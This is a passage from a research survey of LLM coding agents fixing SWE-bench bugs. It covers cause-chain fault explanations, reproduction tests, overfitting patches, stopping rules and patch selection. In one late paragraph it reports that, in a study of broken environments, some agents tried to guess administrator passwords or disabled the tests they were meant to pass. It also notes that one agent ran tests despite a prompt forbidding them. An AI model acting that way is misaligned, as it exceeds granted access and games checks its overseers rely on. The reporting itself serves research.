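| Verified, location clues removed | 68.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (issues with images) | 33.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, bugs only | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

A description of the cause helped more than a location on three of the four sets, but was no better on SWE-bench Pro, where fixes spread over more files. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a real tool would achieve, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the gold patch. It was told not to state the fix, but a good description of a cause often implies one.

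### Why a location is not an explanation

Smytzek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function called `middle`, which should return the middle one of three numbers. Ochiai-style scoring correctly ranks line 6, which returns `y`, as the most suspicious. But line 6 also runs in a passing test where `x` equals `y`, so returning `y` is correct, whereas in the failing test `y` is smaller than `x`. The ranking omits this comparison, which a programmer needs to see what is wrong.

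Their program, FORECAST, extracts such comparisons automatically and arranges them in what they call a cause chain:

1. It runs the failing tests and a selection of passing tests that use the same code. A modified copy of the program records facts about each run, such as which conditions hold, how values compare, and where the program sets and uses each variable.
2. It merges the runs into one tree of function calls. A function that the program reaches by two routes appears twice.
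3. At each call that passing and failing runs share, it scores how well each fact separates them.
4. If no single fact separates them perfectly, it tries pairs of facts joined by "and" or "or". It also adds any call that only failing runs make.
5. It drops facts that score below 0.6, removes duplicates, and keeps the ten best at most, in the order in which they occurred.
6. It adds this list to the end of the issue, with the file and line for each fact.

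The score in step 3 is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

```
MCC = (tp × tn − fp × fn) / sqrt((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))
```

`tp` and `fn` count the failing observations in which the fact holds and does not hold, and `fp` and `tn` are the same counts for passing observations. With one observation per test, a fact that holds in both failing tests and one of seven passing tests scores 0.76. A fact that holds in all nine tests scores 0 because it does not separate failing tests from passing ones. A line that all nine tests run still gets an Ochiai score of 0.47.

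Smytzek and colleagues show the result on a small calculator that adds when it should subtract. It has two failing tests and seven passing ones. FORECAST starts with 19 facts and keeps four. One is that a multiplication called the subtraction code, which didn't happen in any passing run. The chain leads to the method that contains the faulty line, but it doesn't include the line itself. The passing test `1 - 0` also runs that line and gets the right answer, because adding 0 and subtracting 0 give the same result.

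The name "cause chain" is slightly too strong. Each fact separates failing runs from passing ones, but FORECAST does not check whether one fact causes the next, or whether removing one would prevent the failure.

### The cause-chain experiment

The earlier comparison of five control structures used only the runs without a chain, which were half of the 6,000 attempts by Smytzek and colleagues. This table gives the success rates with the chain and the gain in percentage points.

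| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 with chain | Gain | Qwen3.5 27B with chain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 67.0% | +11.0 | 65.3% | +25.0 |
| SWE-agent | 71.3% | +18.0 | 54.3% | +31.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 70.0% | +10.3 | 64.3% | +20.0 |
| RepairAgent | 89.3% | +45.0 | 56.7% | +40.0 |
| Agentless | 56.7% | +27.7 | 40.0% | +8.3 |

Across all five systems, the share of tasks resolved rose from 48.5% to 70.9% with Haiku and from 31.2% to 56.1% with Qwen. Every gain was statistically significant and persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. Four of the systems did better with Qwen and the chain than with Haiku alone, and the fifth, SWE-agent, did about as well.

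To find out what the agents were using, the researchers replaced the chain with other information. They tested this with Qwen on mini-SWE-agent and RepairAgent. The table gives the number of tasks resolved out of 300, and the first two rows are averages over three runs.

| Added to the issue | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| Cause chain | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| Chain from another bug in the same project | 119 | 54 |
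| Same facts in random order | 150 | 96 |
| Only the locations of the facts | 125 | 66 |
| Ochiai's ten top-ranked methods | 126 | – |
| Failing tests and their output | 150 | – |
| Cause chain and test output | 234 | – |

Giving agents the chain from a different bug produced no gain, so they were not simply responding to a longer or more confident prompt. The locations alone produced about a tenth of the gain from the bug's own chain, which fits the weak results of the localization tools. Test output, including error messages and failed checks, produced 40% of it. The order of the facts also mattered, but replacing the linking phrase "leads to" with "then" made almost no difference.

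### Where the chain comes from

FORECAST builds its chains from the developers' tests, including the hidden fail-to-pass tests used to judge the fix. When given a chain, even SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and Agentless get information about how the hidden tests run, which a person reporting a bug would rarely have.

The chains do not simply reveal the fix. Only 12% include a line that the gold patch changes or one right next to its changes, and a manual check of the most revealing chains found none that stated the fix. The agents gained nearly as much on tasks whose chain named none of the files in the gold patch. RepairAgent gained the most even though it could already run the tests that decide whether a fix passes, so access to those tests cannot explain the whole effect. Because it had that access, though, its 89.3% is weak evidence of how it would do on a new bug report.

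Computing a chain takes a median of 40 minutes of machine time, and more than three hours for 21 of the 300 tasks. The computation uses no language model, and a team can reuse one chain for any number of attempts at the same bug. The chain also shortened many repairs, and tokens per resolved task fell by 60% with Haiku and 50% with Qwen.

### If the agent has to write the failing test

The method can work directly when a failing test already exists, for example when a code change breaks a project's automated tests. For an ordinary bug report, the agent would first have to write a failing test. Smytzek and colleagues did not evaluate this case, so how much the method would help is unknown.

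*ReProAgent* (2026), which writes failing tests from issues, starts by locating the bug and analysing its root cause. An agent that has already done that work would probably gain less from a chain. If it has done the work badly, the test may fail for the wrong reason, and the chain will trace the wrong failure. Chains built from System A's two crashed scripts, for example, would have led into Django's settings code. A chain from another bug did no detectable harm in the experiment, but nobody has tested a misleading chain about the bug at hand.

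The 40% recovered by test output is not a safe estimate either, because the output of the developers' tests can include the exact expected result, while an agent's own test contains only the agent's guess at it. The gains of 22 to 25 points are therefore best read as what a chain can add when someone has already written a correct failing test.

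## Reproducing the bug and testing the fix

An agent reproduces a bug by working out from the report what the program should do, writing a short test for that behaviour, and running it on the unfixed code, where it should fail. After editing the code, the agent reruns the test and has to decide whether a pass is enough evidence to submit the fix.

### Tests that can detect the bug and tests that cannot

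Here are two tests an agent might write for the username bug:

```python
def test_rejects_newline(self):
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        ASCIIUsernameValidator()("alice\n")

def test_accepts_alice(self):
    ASCIIUsernameValidator()("alice")
```

The first test passes only if the validator raises an error for `alice\n`, which is `alice` followed by a newline. It fails on the original code, which accepts that name, and passes once the pattern ends in `\Z`. The second test passes if the validator accepts plain `alice`. It passes both before and after the fix, so it can't show whether the newline bug is fixed.

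An agent could easily fix only one of the two faulty classes. The table shows what happens if it fixes the class for plain English letters but not the one for letters in any script.

| Test | Original code | One class fixed | Both classes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-English class rejects `alice` plus a newline | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Any-script class rejects `alice` plus a newline | Fails | Fails | Passes |
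| Plain-English class accepts `alice` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent with only the first test would see it fail, make half of the fix, see the test pass and submit a wrong patch, even though it had gone through all four phases of the standard plan. *ReProAgent* has a separate planning stage between finding the root cause and writing the test, which gives the agent a chance to notice that there are two classes to cover.

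A script's failure is useful only if the bug caused it. System A's first two scripts crashed for a reason unrelated to usernames, and it had already edited the validators when it ran the third. It could easily have checked the third script by setting its edit aside with `git stash`, running the script on the old code and then restoring the edit.

### What agents write when left to decide

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,000 mini-SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. The standard prompt only recommends testing edge cases, so each model chose how to test. Claude Opus 4.5 created a test file on 83.6% of tasks and resolved 74.4% of all tasks. GPT-5.2 created one on 2.4% and resolved 71.8%, and Kimi K2 Thinking created one on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The test-file figures include only Python files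 with names like `test_x.py`, so they miss a script called `reproduce.py` or a check typed directly into the shell.

The test files contained more print statements than assertions. An assertion fails if the program doesn't produce the expected result, while a print statement only displays a value, and the model has to notice whether the value is wrong. Printing is a good way to learn how unfamiliar code behaves, but a script that only prints values gives no clear pass or fail when the agent reruns it.

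Chen and colleagues then reran four models with prompts that asked for more or fewer new test files. The prompts changed whether the agents wrote any on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of tasks resolved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant.

The model that repairs the most bugs also isn't always the best at writing tests. On 83 tasks in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the most bugs, 65.9% on average across three agents. Qwen3.8 had the highest success rate at writing tests, 73.1%, about nine points above Sol's.

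### How often a generated test is wrong

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patch passes a generated test but is still wrong. For each of 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Agentless wrote a patch and e-Otter++ wrote a test from the issue and the old code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, the first patch passed its generated test on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's real tests. With the older GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Researchers call these overfitting patches, because they satisfy the available tests without fixing the whole problem.

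Part of the problem may be that the same model wrote both the patch and the test. If it misreads the issue, both can contain the same mistake.

Revising a patch until it passes a generated test leads to more overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues took the 220 tasks on which Claude's first patch had failed its generated test and let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passing patches, and in 18 of those cases the model changed only the program. Fourteen of the 22 patches failed the real tests. Of the other eight, one had been correct before revision, and the revisions also broke two correct patches, so the net gain was five resolved tasks.

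One of the failures involved Django's admin pages, which displayed stored JSON data in Python notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. The generated test checked only the value `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch converted values to JSON and showed a placeholder for anything it could not convert. It passed the generated test but failed the developers' test, which also included a value that is not valid JSON and that Django was supposed to show in Python notation.

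Even perfect tests would have helped these older systems only modestly. When Ahmed and colleagues used the developers' own tests in the revision loop, Claude resolved 14 more of the 449 tasks. About 6% of the patches that passed those tests caused some of the project's existing tests to fail.

A test can also be wrong in the opposite way and reject a correct patch. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, built a benchmark that counts both errors. It has 619 tasks in ten programming languages and 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for them. Under the official tests, 27,749 of the patches are correct and 54,830 are wrong. An agent reads an issue and writes tests, which the benchmark runs on the buggy code, the developers' fix and every patch for that task. It reports four main scores:

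- **Recognition** is the share of tasks on which the agent's tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the developers' fix.
- **Rejection** is the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, averaged over tasks.
- **Acceptance** is the share of correct patches that the tests accept, averaged the same way.
- **Joint validation** is the share of tasks on which the tests recognize the developers' fix and judge every patch correctly.

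Suppose the username task came with two wrong patches. One fixes only the plain-English class, and the other loses the backslash in both classes, so that every username must end in a capital Z. One test checks that the plain-English class rejects `alice` plus a newline. The developers' fix passes it, but so do both wrong patches, because the first fixes that class and the second rejects any name that doesn't end in Z. The test's rejection score is therefore 0. The three tests in the earlier table together reject both patches, and the one that checks that plain `alice` is accepted catches the lost backslash.

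| Model | Recognition | Rejection | Acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.9% | 80.5% | 44.6% | 3.9% |

Joint validation is a strict standard because tasks have 133 patches on average and a single wrong verdict fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks whose bugs most models could easily reproduce. The differences among the top three models are not statistically significant. The acceptance column is more useful to a developer who wants to filter patches with generated tests, since Sol's tests would discard about half of the correct patches.

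One of Sol's tests shows how this happens. The Caddy web server failed to start when its `default_bind` option listed more than one address. Sol's test failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. But it also required an error when the option was empty, which the issue never mentions, so it rejected a correct patch. It didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so it accepted a patch that the benchmark counts as wrong. The issue doesn't mention order either, so it is debatable whether accepting that patch was a mistake. The official tests also have faults, which carry over to the benchmark's labels.

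Training a model to write tests may also improve its repairs. Lu and colleagues trained one version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on repair runs and a second version on both repair runs and a large set of test-writing runs. The second version resolved an average of 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 67.5% for the first, and 50.7% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 46.6%. Its runs on Verified averaged 81 steps, while the first version's averaged 107. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same amount of extra repair data, so some of the gain may come from more training data.

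### Replaying each check on the buggy code

These studies score tests that a system set out to write. In the middle of a repair, agents also run existing tests and quick scripts, and they treat a pass as a good sign. Xu and Wu measured how often such a pass says anything about the bug. Their method has four steps:

1. After the agent's first edit to the program, the software records every command that checks something, along with the state of the files at that moment.
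2. It separates the agent's test files from its changes to the program.
3. It reruns the command with those test files on the buggy code, on the agent's version of the code (the candidate) and on the gold patch.
4. It classifies the check by the pattern of passes and failures.

They applied this to 643 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of issues newer than the model's training data. The runs contained 3,730 checks, of which 2,548 had passed when the agent ran them and gave usable results on all three versions.

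| Buggy code | Agent's version | Gold patch | What the pass means | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The check detects the bug | 1,007 |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The check fits only the agent's own patch | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The patch did not break what the check covers | 1,141 |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | The check is misleading | 30 |

The last two rows make up 46.0% of the total, and none of those passes is evidence about whether the agent fixed the bug. The test that accepts `alice` belongs in the third row. A test in the second row might compare Django's pattern, character by character, with the one Grosse proposed. It would fail on the old code and pass on System A's patch, but it would reject the developers' fix, which kept the `^`.

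The effort behind the 46.0% is still useful, because an agent also needs to know that it has broken nothing. System B's 494 passing tests would fall in the third row. It is more worrying that, when Xu and Wu did not intervene, the agent submitted a patch in 23.8% of runs after collecting only passes of the last two kinds. That figure may be slightly too high, because the recording starts at the first edit and misses any script that the agent used to reproduce the bug before then and never reran.

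They then tested whether agents do better when they know this. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, after each new passing check, the agent received a general reminder to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the third, the software immediately reran each new passing check on the buggy code and reported to the agent whether it passed there too.

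| Share of runs | No message | Reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with no passing check that detects the bug | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one check that detects the bug | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Resolved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The replay result cut the share of poorly supported submissions by 7.8 points more than the reminder did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9 points. Xu and Wu had decided beforehand that a difference of 10 points would matter in practice, so the effect is real but may be small. The replay added a median of only 11 seconds per run. Repair success did not change detectably.

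Two smaller repeats on 20 of the tasks suggest that the benefit depends on the setup. In a scaffold that requires a plan and a verification phase, only 8.3% of runs ended on such weak evidence, which left little to improve. With the related model GPT-5.6 Terra, the share was 40.5%. The reminder alone reduced it by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result did not reduce it further.

Better evidence did not produce more fixes. A better test can't improve a patch that is already right, and if the patch is wrong because the agent misunderstood the issue, a new test that fails on the old code may contain the same misunderstanding. The evidence is still useful to whoever reviews the patch. A statistical model given only basic facts about a task predicted success little better than chance, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding information about which kinds of checks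 the run included raised the score to 0.69.

### Repairing without running the code

If so many checks are uninformative, agents might do nearly as well without running anything. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Run or Not to Run*, using the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. Three agents attempted each task under five conditions, for 3,000 attempts in all.

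In the "forbidden" condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. Two other conditions limited the agent to one test run and three test runs, respectively. In the fourth, the agent could run tests any number of times but was told that each run had a cost. The fifth set no limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

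| Agent and model | Tasks | Forbidden | One run | Three runs | Cost warning | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
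| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, the average gap between no limit and a ban was 1.25 points, which is not statistically significant. The ban cut Claude Code's tokens by 56% to 62% and its running time by about half, but cut Codex's tokens by only 1% to 14%. With a ban, a team also doesn't have to set up a working environment for every project.

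Claude Code did not fully follow the prompt and still attempted about 0.8 test runs per task. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. Claude Code resolved 63 tasks, compared with 67 with no limit.

The agents' behaviour helps explain the small gap. Depending on the agent and the condition, 54% to 66% of the commercial agents' attempts involved a single edit. On the tasks these agents resolved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file over 95% of the time in either condition.

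The agents' own tests seldom exposed a wrong patch. On the tasks that Claude Code failed both with and without execution, 80 of its unlimited runs tested the patch, and 65 of those (81%) had at least one pass. All 52 comparable Codex runs did too. These figures count any pass after the first edit, even from an unrelated existing test, so they overstate how often the agents had good reason to trust their patches.

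The small Qwen model did best when limited to one test run. With no limit, test output took up much of its 65,000-token context window, and the model produced a patch for 50 of the Lite tasks, compared with 74 under the one-run limit.

### Why other experiments found that testing matters

Other evidence supports testing. GPT-5 mini did much worse when Liu and colleagues removed validation from its plan, and Agentless resolved more tasks when it could run tests. In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), a study of bugs in software that connects language models to outside tools, half of the successful runs used feedback from at least one failed patch.

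Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment removed. Lin's agents knew they could not run the code, so they could put their effort into reading it. Agents whose plan left out validation could still run tests, but some apparently took the shorter plan as an instruction to skip them. Agentless uses tests to choose among 40 patches, so a test that rejects some of them helps even if nobody revises a patch in response.

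Task difficulty matters too, because testing can raise the success rate only when the first patch is wrong, the test shows it, and the agent can then find a better one. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of each run and later ran the benchmark's tests on every version. In runs that reached a correct patch at some point, Qwen3-Coder's first edit to the source code was already correct in 82% of cases on SWE-bench Verified. For Seed-OSS, another open model, the figure was 38% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Testing would therefore have more room to help on Pro, but Lin and colleagues did not run an experiment there.

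They checked whether execution helped more on larger fixes and found no such trend. But only 13 of the Verified tasks had gold patches with four or more separate changes, too few to support a conclusion either way. Claude Code resolved six of those tasks without execution and three with it.

The samples are also limited to the first 100 tasks of each set, not a random selection. With 100 tasks per comparison, only Codex on Verified gave a result precise enough to rule out a gap of more than five points. The models may have memorized some of the fixes. Lin and colleagues respond that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified, but Verified's tasks come from a benchmark published in 2023, and the fixes were public on the projects' own pages before that.

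Banning a strong model from running code probably lowers its score on small, well-described Python bugs by a few points at most, and can save a lot of money. This result doesn't apply to weaker models that need a reminder to check their work, to harder tasks, or to teams that need evidence for a reviewer.

### When to stop

Most agents keep working long after their patch is correct. Cim and colleagues define termination lag as the number of steps between the first correct patch and the end of the run. If an agent writes a correct patch at step 30 and submits at step 48, the lag is 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run.

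On SWE-bench Verified, the median lag in successful runs was 35% of the run for Qwen3-Coder, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for the open model Laguna-XS.2. Agents spent 48% to 63% of these extra steps checking their work and another 15% to 29% reading and searching. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

These percentages are the savings from a perfectly timed stop, which no agent could manage without the hidden tests. The same checks also lead agents to fix some patches that are still wrong, but the lag excludes those fixes because it is measured from the first correct patch.

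Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, tested rules for when an agent should submit its patch. Using about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models, they worked out what each rule would have submitted and at what cost. They define a self-test as a command that runs the project's tests after the agent has changed the code. The simplest rule submits the patch as soon as a self-test passes. A stricter one waits until two self-tests in a row have passed on the same patch.

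Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing self-test. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of such runs in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ended up submitting the patch it had at the first pass in 80% to 87% of cases. Stopping at the first pass saved 24% to 31% of the total cost but lost up to 3.9 points of success. In a repeat on 386 new runs, stopping at the second pass saved 22.8% and lost 1.0 point. Yang and colleagues had decided to accept a loss of at most two points, and the repeat could not rule out a larger one.

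The loss from a stopping rule is the product of three quantities:

```
loss = r × u × d
```

Here `r` is the share of runs that the rule stops, and `u` is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have changed its patch later. `d` is the average gain from such a change, counting a repaired patch as +1, a broken one as −1 and no difference as 0. For Qwen3.6 in SWE-agent, `u` was 0.40 and `d` was 0.08. If the two-pass rule stopped 90% of runs, the loss would be 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.08, or about 2.9 points, close to the measured 2.8. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, `d` was negative because later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised its success rate by 0.9 points.

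A developer can measure `r` and `u` from ordinary runs. Only `d` requires tasks with known answers.

Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where a self-test had passed. One likely reason is that a self-test can consist entirely of old tests that never covered the bug. System B's 494 tests would have satisfied the first-pass rule even if System B had corrected only one of the two validator classes. The rules don't require that a passing test failed on the old code. Xu and Wu's replay could check this in a few seconds of computing, though neither study tried combining the replay with the rules.

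Instructions to stop earlier had little effect. A prompt to submit once the relevant tests passed cut costs by 8.4%. When the researchers gave the model the option to submit at its first passing self-test, it did so in 6% to 7% of cases, although 61% to 72% of the patches it kept working on were already correct. Training worked better. The researchers cut the model's own runs at the point where the same patch passed for the second time, and trained the model to submit there. Over six repetitions on unseen tasks, the trained model cost 30.0% less and scored an average of 1.2 points lower, though the results again don't rule out a larger loss.

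An agent may also need to stop because it cannot finish the task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) broke the environments of solvable repair tasks, for example by making the source files read-only. When only a person could fix the fault, the agent found enough evidence that it needed outside help in 98.6% of runs, usually within the first ten steps. A third of the runs still used all 80 steps. In some runs, the agent tried to guess administrator passwords or disabled the tests it was supposed to pass.

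A tool for handing the problem to a person cut the share of agents that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. The benefit varied by model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. A few agents gave up on tasks they could have finished by retrying.

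## Running several attempts and choosing one

An agent that submits a wrong patch may write a correct one if it starts again. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so an agent run twice on the same bug can open different files, write different tests and submit different patches.

When Smytzek and colleagues repeated their runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the number of tasks one configuration solved varied by at most seven, but two runs of the same configuration disagreed on 12 to 73 individual tasks. The largest disagreement came from mini-SWE-agent with Qwen and a cause chain, whose three runs solved 196, 198 and 201 tasks. Two of those runs disagreed on 73 tasks, so each must have solved about 35 that the other failed. The totals stay steady because these differences roughly cancel out.

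In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran one agent eight times on SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3.5 27B as its model. Each run solved between 334 and 343 of the 500 tasks. The same 234 tasks were solved in every run, and 92 were solved in none. The other 174, about a third of the benchmark, were solved in some runs but not others.

### What extra attempts can add

Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others. Three attempts all fail 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so at least one is correct 87.5% of the time. If the selector that chooses which patch to submit picks a correct one 80% of the time when there is one, the agent submits a correct patch 0.8 × 87.5% = 70% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one would be correct 99.9% of the time, but with the same 80% selector the agent would still submit a correct patch only about 80% of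 the time.

Real attempts also fall well short of the 87.5%, because they tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks. In *Trae Agent* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each SWE-bench Verified task three times, with an average success rate of 61.3%. If the attempts were independent, at least one would be correct on 94% of tasks and all three on 23%. In fact, at least one was correct on 70.0% of tasks and all three on 50.6%.

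Extra attempts help less than an agent's average success rate suggests, mainly because some tasks are much harder than others. If an agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average is 50%, but three attempts produce at least one correct patch on only 57% of tasks. The attempts also use the same model and issue description, so if the description leaves out a requirement, every attempt is likely to miss it.

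Different models are less likely to fail on the same tasks than one model trying repeatedly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 made one attempt each, at least one was correct on 73.4% of tasks, a higher share than with three Claude attempts. But the average attempt was weaker, at 56.3%, and the attempt the selector chose was correct on 65.7% of tasks, compared with 66.4% when it chose among three Claude attempts.

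### Voting and judging

The simplest selector is a majority vote. The program groups identical patches and submits one from the largest group, as Agentless does with its 40 candidate patches. In Gao and Tian's *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), the program applies each patch, parses the resulting code into a tree and ignores comments, so patches that differ only in layout or comments count as identical.

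Voting works if runs that agree are more likely to be right, and it fails when many runs make the same easy mistake. On the username bug, two of five attempts might fix both validator classes with `\A` and `\Z`, one might fix both while keeping `^`, and two might change only the plain-English class. Three of the five patches are correct, but they fall into two groups, so a correct patch ties with a wrong one.

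*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that a production system's original selector often passed over patches that came with a test, probably because two runs seldom write the same test. One revised selector groups patches by the fix alone and, within a group, prefers a patch that has a test.

Another approach is to have a judging model read the issue and the candidates and pick one. Gao and Tian tried this with OpenAI's o1, after removing candidates that broke existing tests. The success rate peaked at five or six candidates and was lower with eight or nine than with three or four, even though the share of tasks with a correct candidate kept rising. *TestGRAD* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judging models on patches from four leading systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The models' choices resolved 78.6% to 79.2% of tasks,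 no more than the 79.2% the best system resolved on its own.

A judge chooses better if it can investigate the code. *Trae Agent* removes duplicate patches and those that fail existing tests, then has an agent read the code and write and run its own tests for up to 30 rounds. Several copies of this agent vote. With three Claude attempts to choose from, the method resolved 66.4% of tasks, while two judges that only read the patches reached 63.1% and 62.3%. Filtering by existing tests kept 93% of the correct patches but removed only a quarter of the wrong ones.

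### Testing the candidates against each other

Existing tests rarely cover the reported bug, and an agent's tests of its own patch are too easy to pass. *EGSS* (Mao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports 440 runs in which the model Kimi-K2 tested its own patch, 157 of which still failed. Tests from other runs are less likely to contain the same mistake as the patch.

Bahrami and colleagues therefore apply every run's tests to every run's patch. Each run leaves behind a patch, some tests for the bug and some regression tests, which check that nothing else has broken. Each patch then gets a score:

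```
score(i) = average over all runs j of (0.3 × B(i,j) + 0.7 × R(i,j))
```

Here `B(i,j)` is the share of run `j`'s bug tests that patch `i` passes, and `R(i,j)` is the same share for run `j`'s regression tests. If two patches score the same, the shorter one is chosen.

Suppose three runs attempt the username bug. The first fixes and tests both classes, and the other two fix and test only the plain-English one. All three patches pass every regression test. The first patch scores 1.00. Each of the others fails half of the first run's bug tests, so it scores 0.3 × (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 + 0.7 = 0.95. The correct patch is chosen, although a majority vote would have picked the partial fix. If each patch were scored only on its own run's tests, all three would score 1.00.

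In the researchers' own grading, this method resolved 376 of the 500 Verified tasks, compared with 346 when each patch was run only against its own tests and 339 for an average single run. But the method's preference for short patches may explain much of the gain, since patches tied for the top score on 304 tasks. A baseline that didn't compare test results resolved 362. Bahrami and colleagues describe this baseline both as ordering patches by size and as taking the first run, but no single run resolved more than 343 tasks, so it probably ordered patches by size. If so, cross-testing resolved only 14 more tasks than choosing by size.

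He and colleagues write tests specifically to tell the candidates apart. Their method works as follows:

1. An agent reads the project's tests, then adds, updates or deletes some.
2. The program runs the new test suite on every candidate patch.
3. If every test gives the same result on all the patches, the agent tries again, for up to eight rounds. It sees a short record of approaches that have repeatedly failed.
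4. Once a test passes on some patches and fails on others, a separate agent uses the result to choose one.

On a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator, the first three test suites checked warning messages, which were the same for every patch. The fourth checked the structure of the generated document and found a difference between the patches.

With patches from four systems, this method resolved 84.2% of Verified tasks. On the same patches, Agentless's selection method reached 80.4% and Trae Agent's reached 80.6%. Without the repeated rounds, the result fell to 75.0%, worse than always using the best system's patch. When a test shows that two patches behave differently, the last agent still has to work out from the issue which behaviour is right.

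A selector can also combine patches. In *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a model reads several candidates, summarizes how they differ and writes a new patch. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) merges individual edits from different candidates without a model or tests. Combining patches could help if one attempt fixed the plain-English class and another fixed only the any-script class.

### Searching a tree of partial repairs

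Independent attempts repeat a lot of work, because each one must find the same files again. Tree search saves partial repairs and branches from them. Each point in the tree is a state of the repair (the files and the history so far), and each branch is a possible next action.

The program needs a rule for choosing which branch to explore. The usual one adds a bonus for branches it has seldom tried:

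```
score = V + C × sqrt(ln(N) / n)
```

`V` is the estimated value of the branch, `N` is the number of times the search has visited the current state, and `n` is the number of times it has taken this branch. The constant `C` sets the size of the bonus. Suppose `C` is 0.5 and the search has visited a state ten times. It took the first branch eight times and the second twice, and their values are 0.7 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.97 and 1.04, so the search takes the second branch next, despite its lower value. If the branch's value is still 0.5 after that visit, its score drops to 0.95 and the search returns to the first.

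In a board game, a program can estimate `V` by playing to the end and seeing who wins. A repair agent can't do this because the tests that decide success are hidden from it. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to estimate `V`. The model reads the whole run so far, including any test results, and returns a number and a written explanation. If the agent later tries again from the same earlier state, it sees the explanation. Without this feedback, it often took nearly the same action again.

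On one bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the agent edited the code, saw its tests pass and finished. The value model gave the result a low score because some cases had no tests. The agent then wrote the missing tests, saw them fail and fixed the bug. But the value model also gave low scores to useful file searches until the researchers wrote separate instructions for judging searches, plans and edits.

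SWE-Search raised success on SWE-bench Lite by 4.0 to 6.7 percentage points across five models from 2024, with GPT-4o going from 25.7% to 31.0%. When the search produced a correct patch, choosing by value estimate found it 73% of the time, and a debate between several agents found it 84% of the time. But Antoniades and colleagues compared up to 100 search steps with one ordinary run, so the gain could come from the extra computation rather than the tree search.

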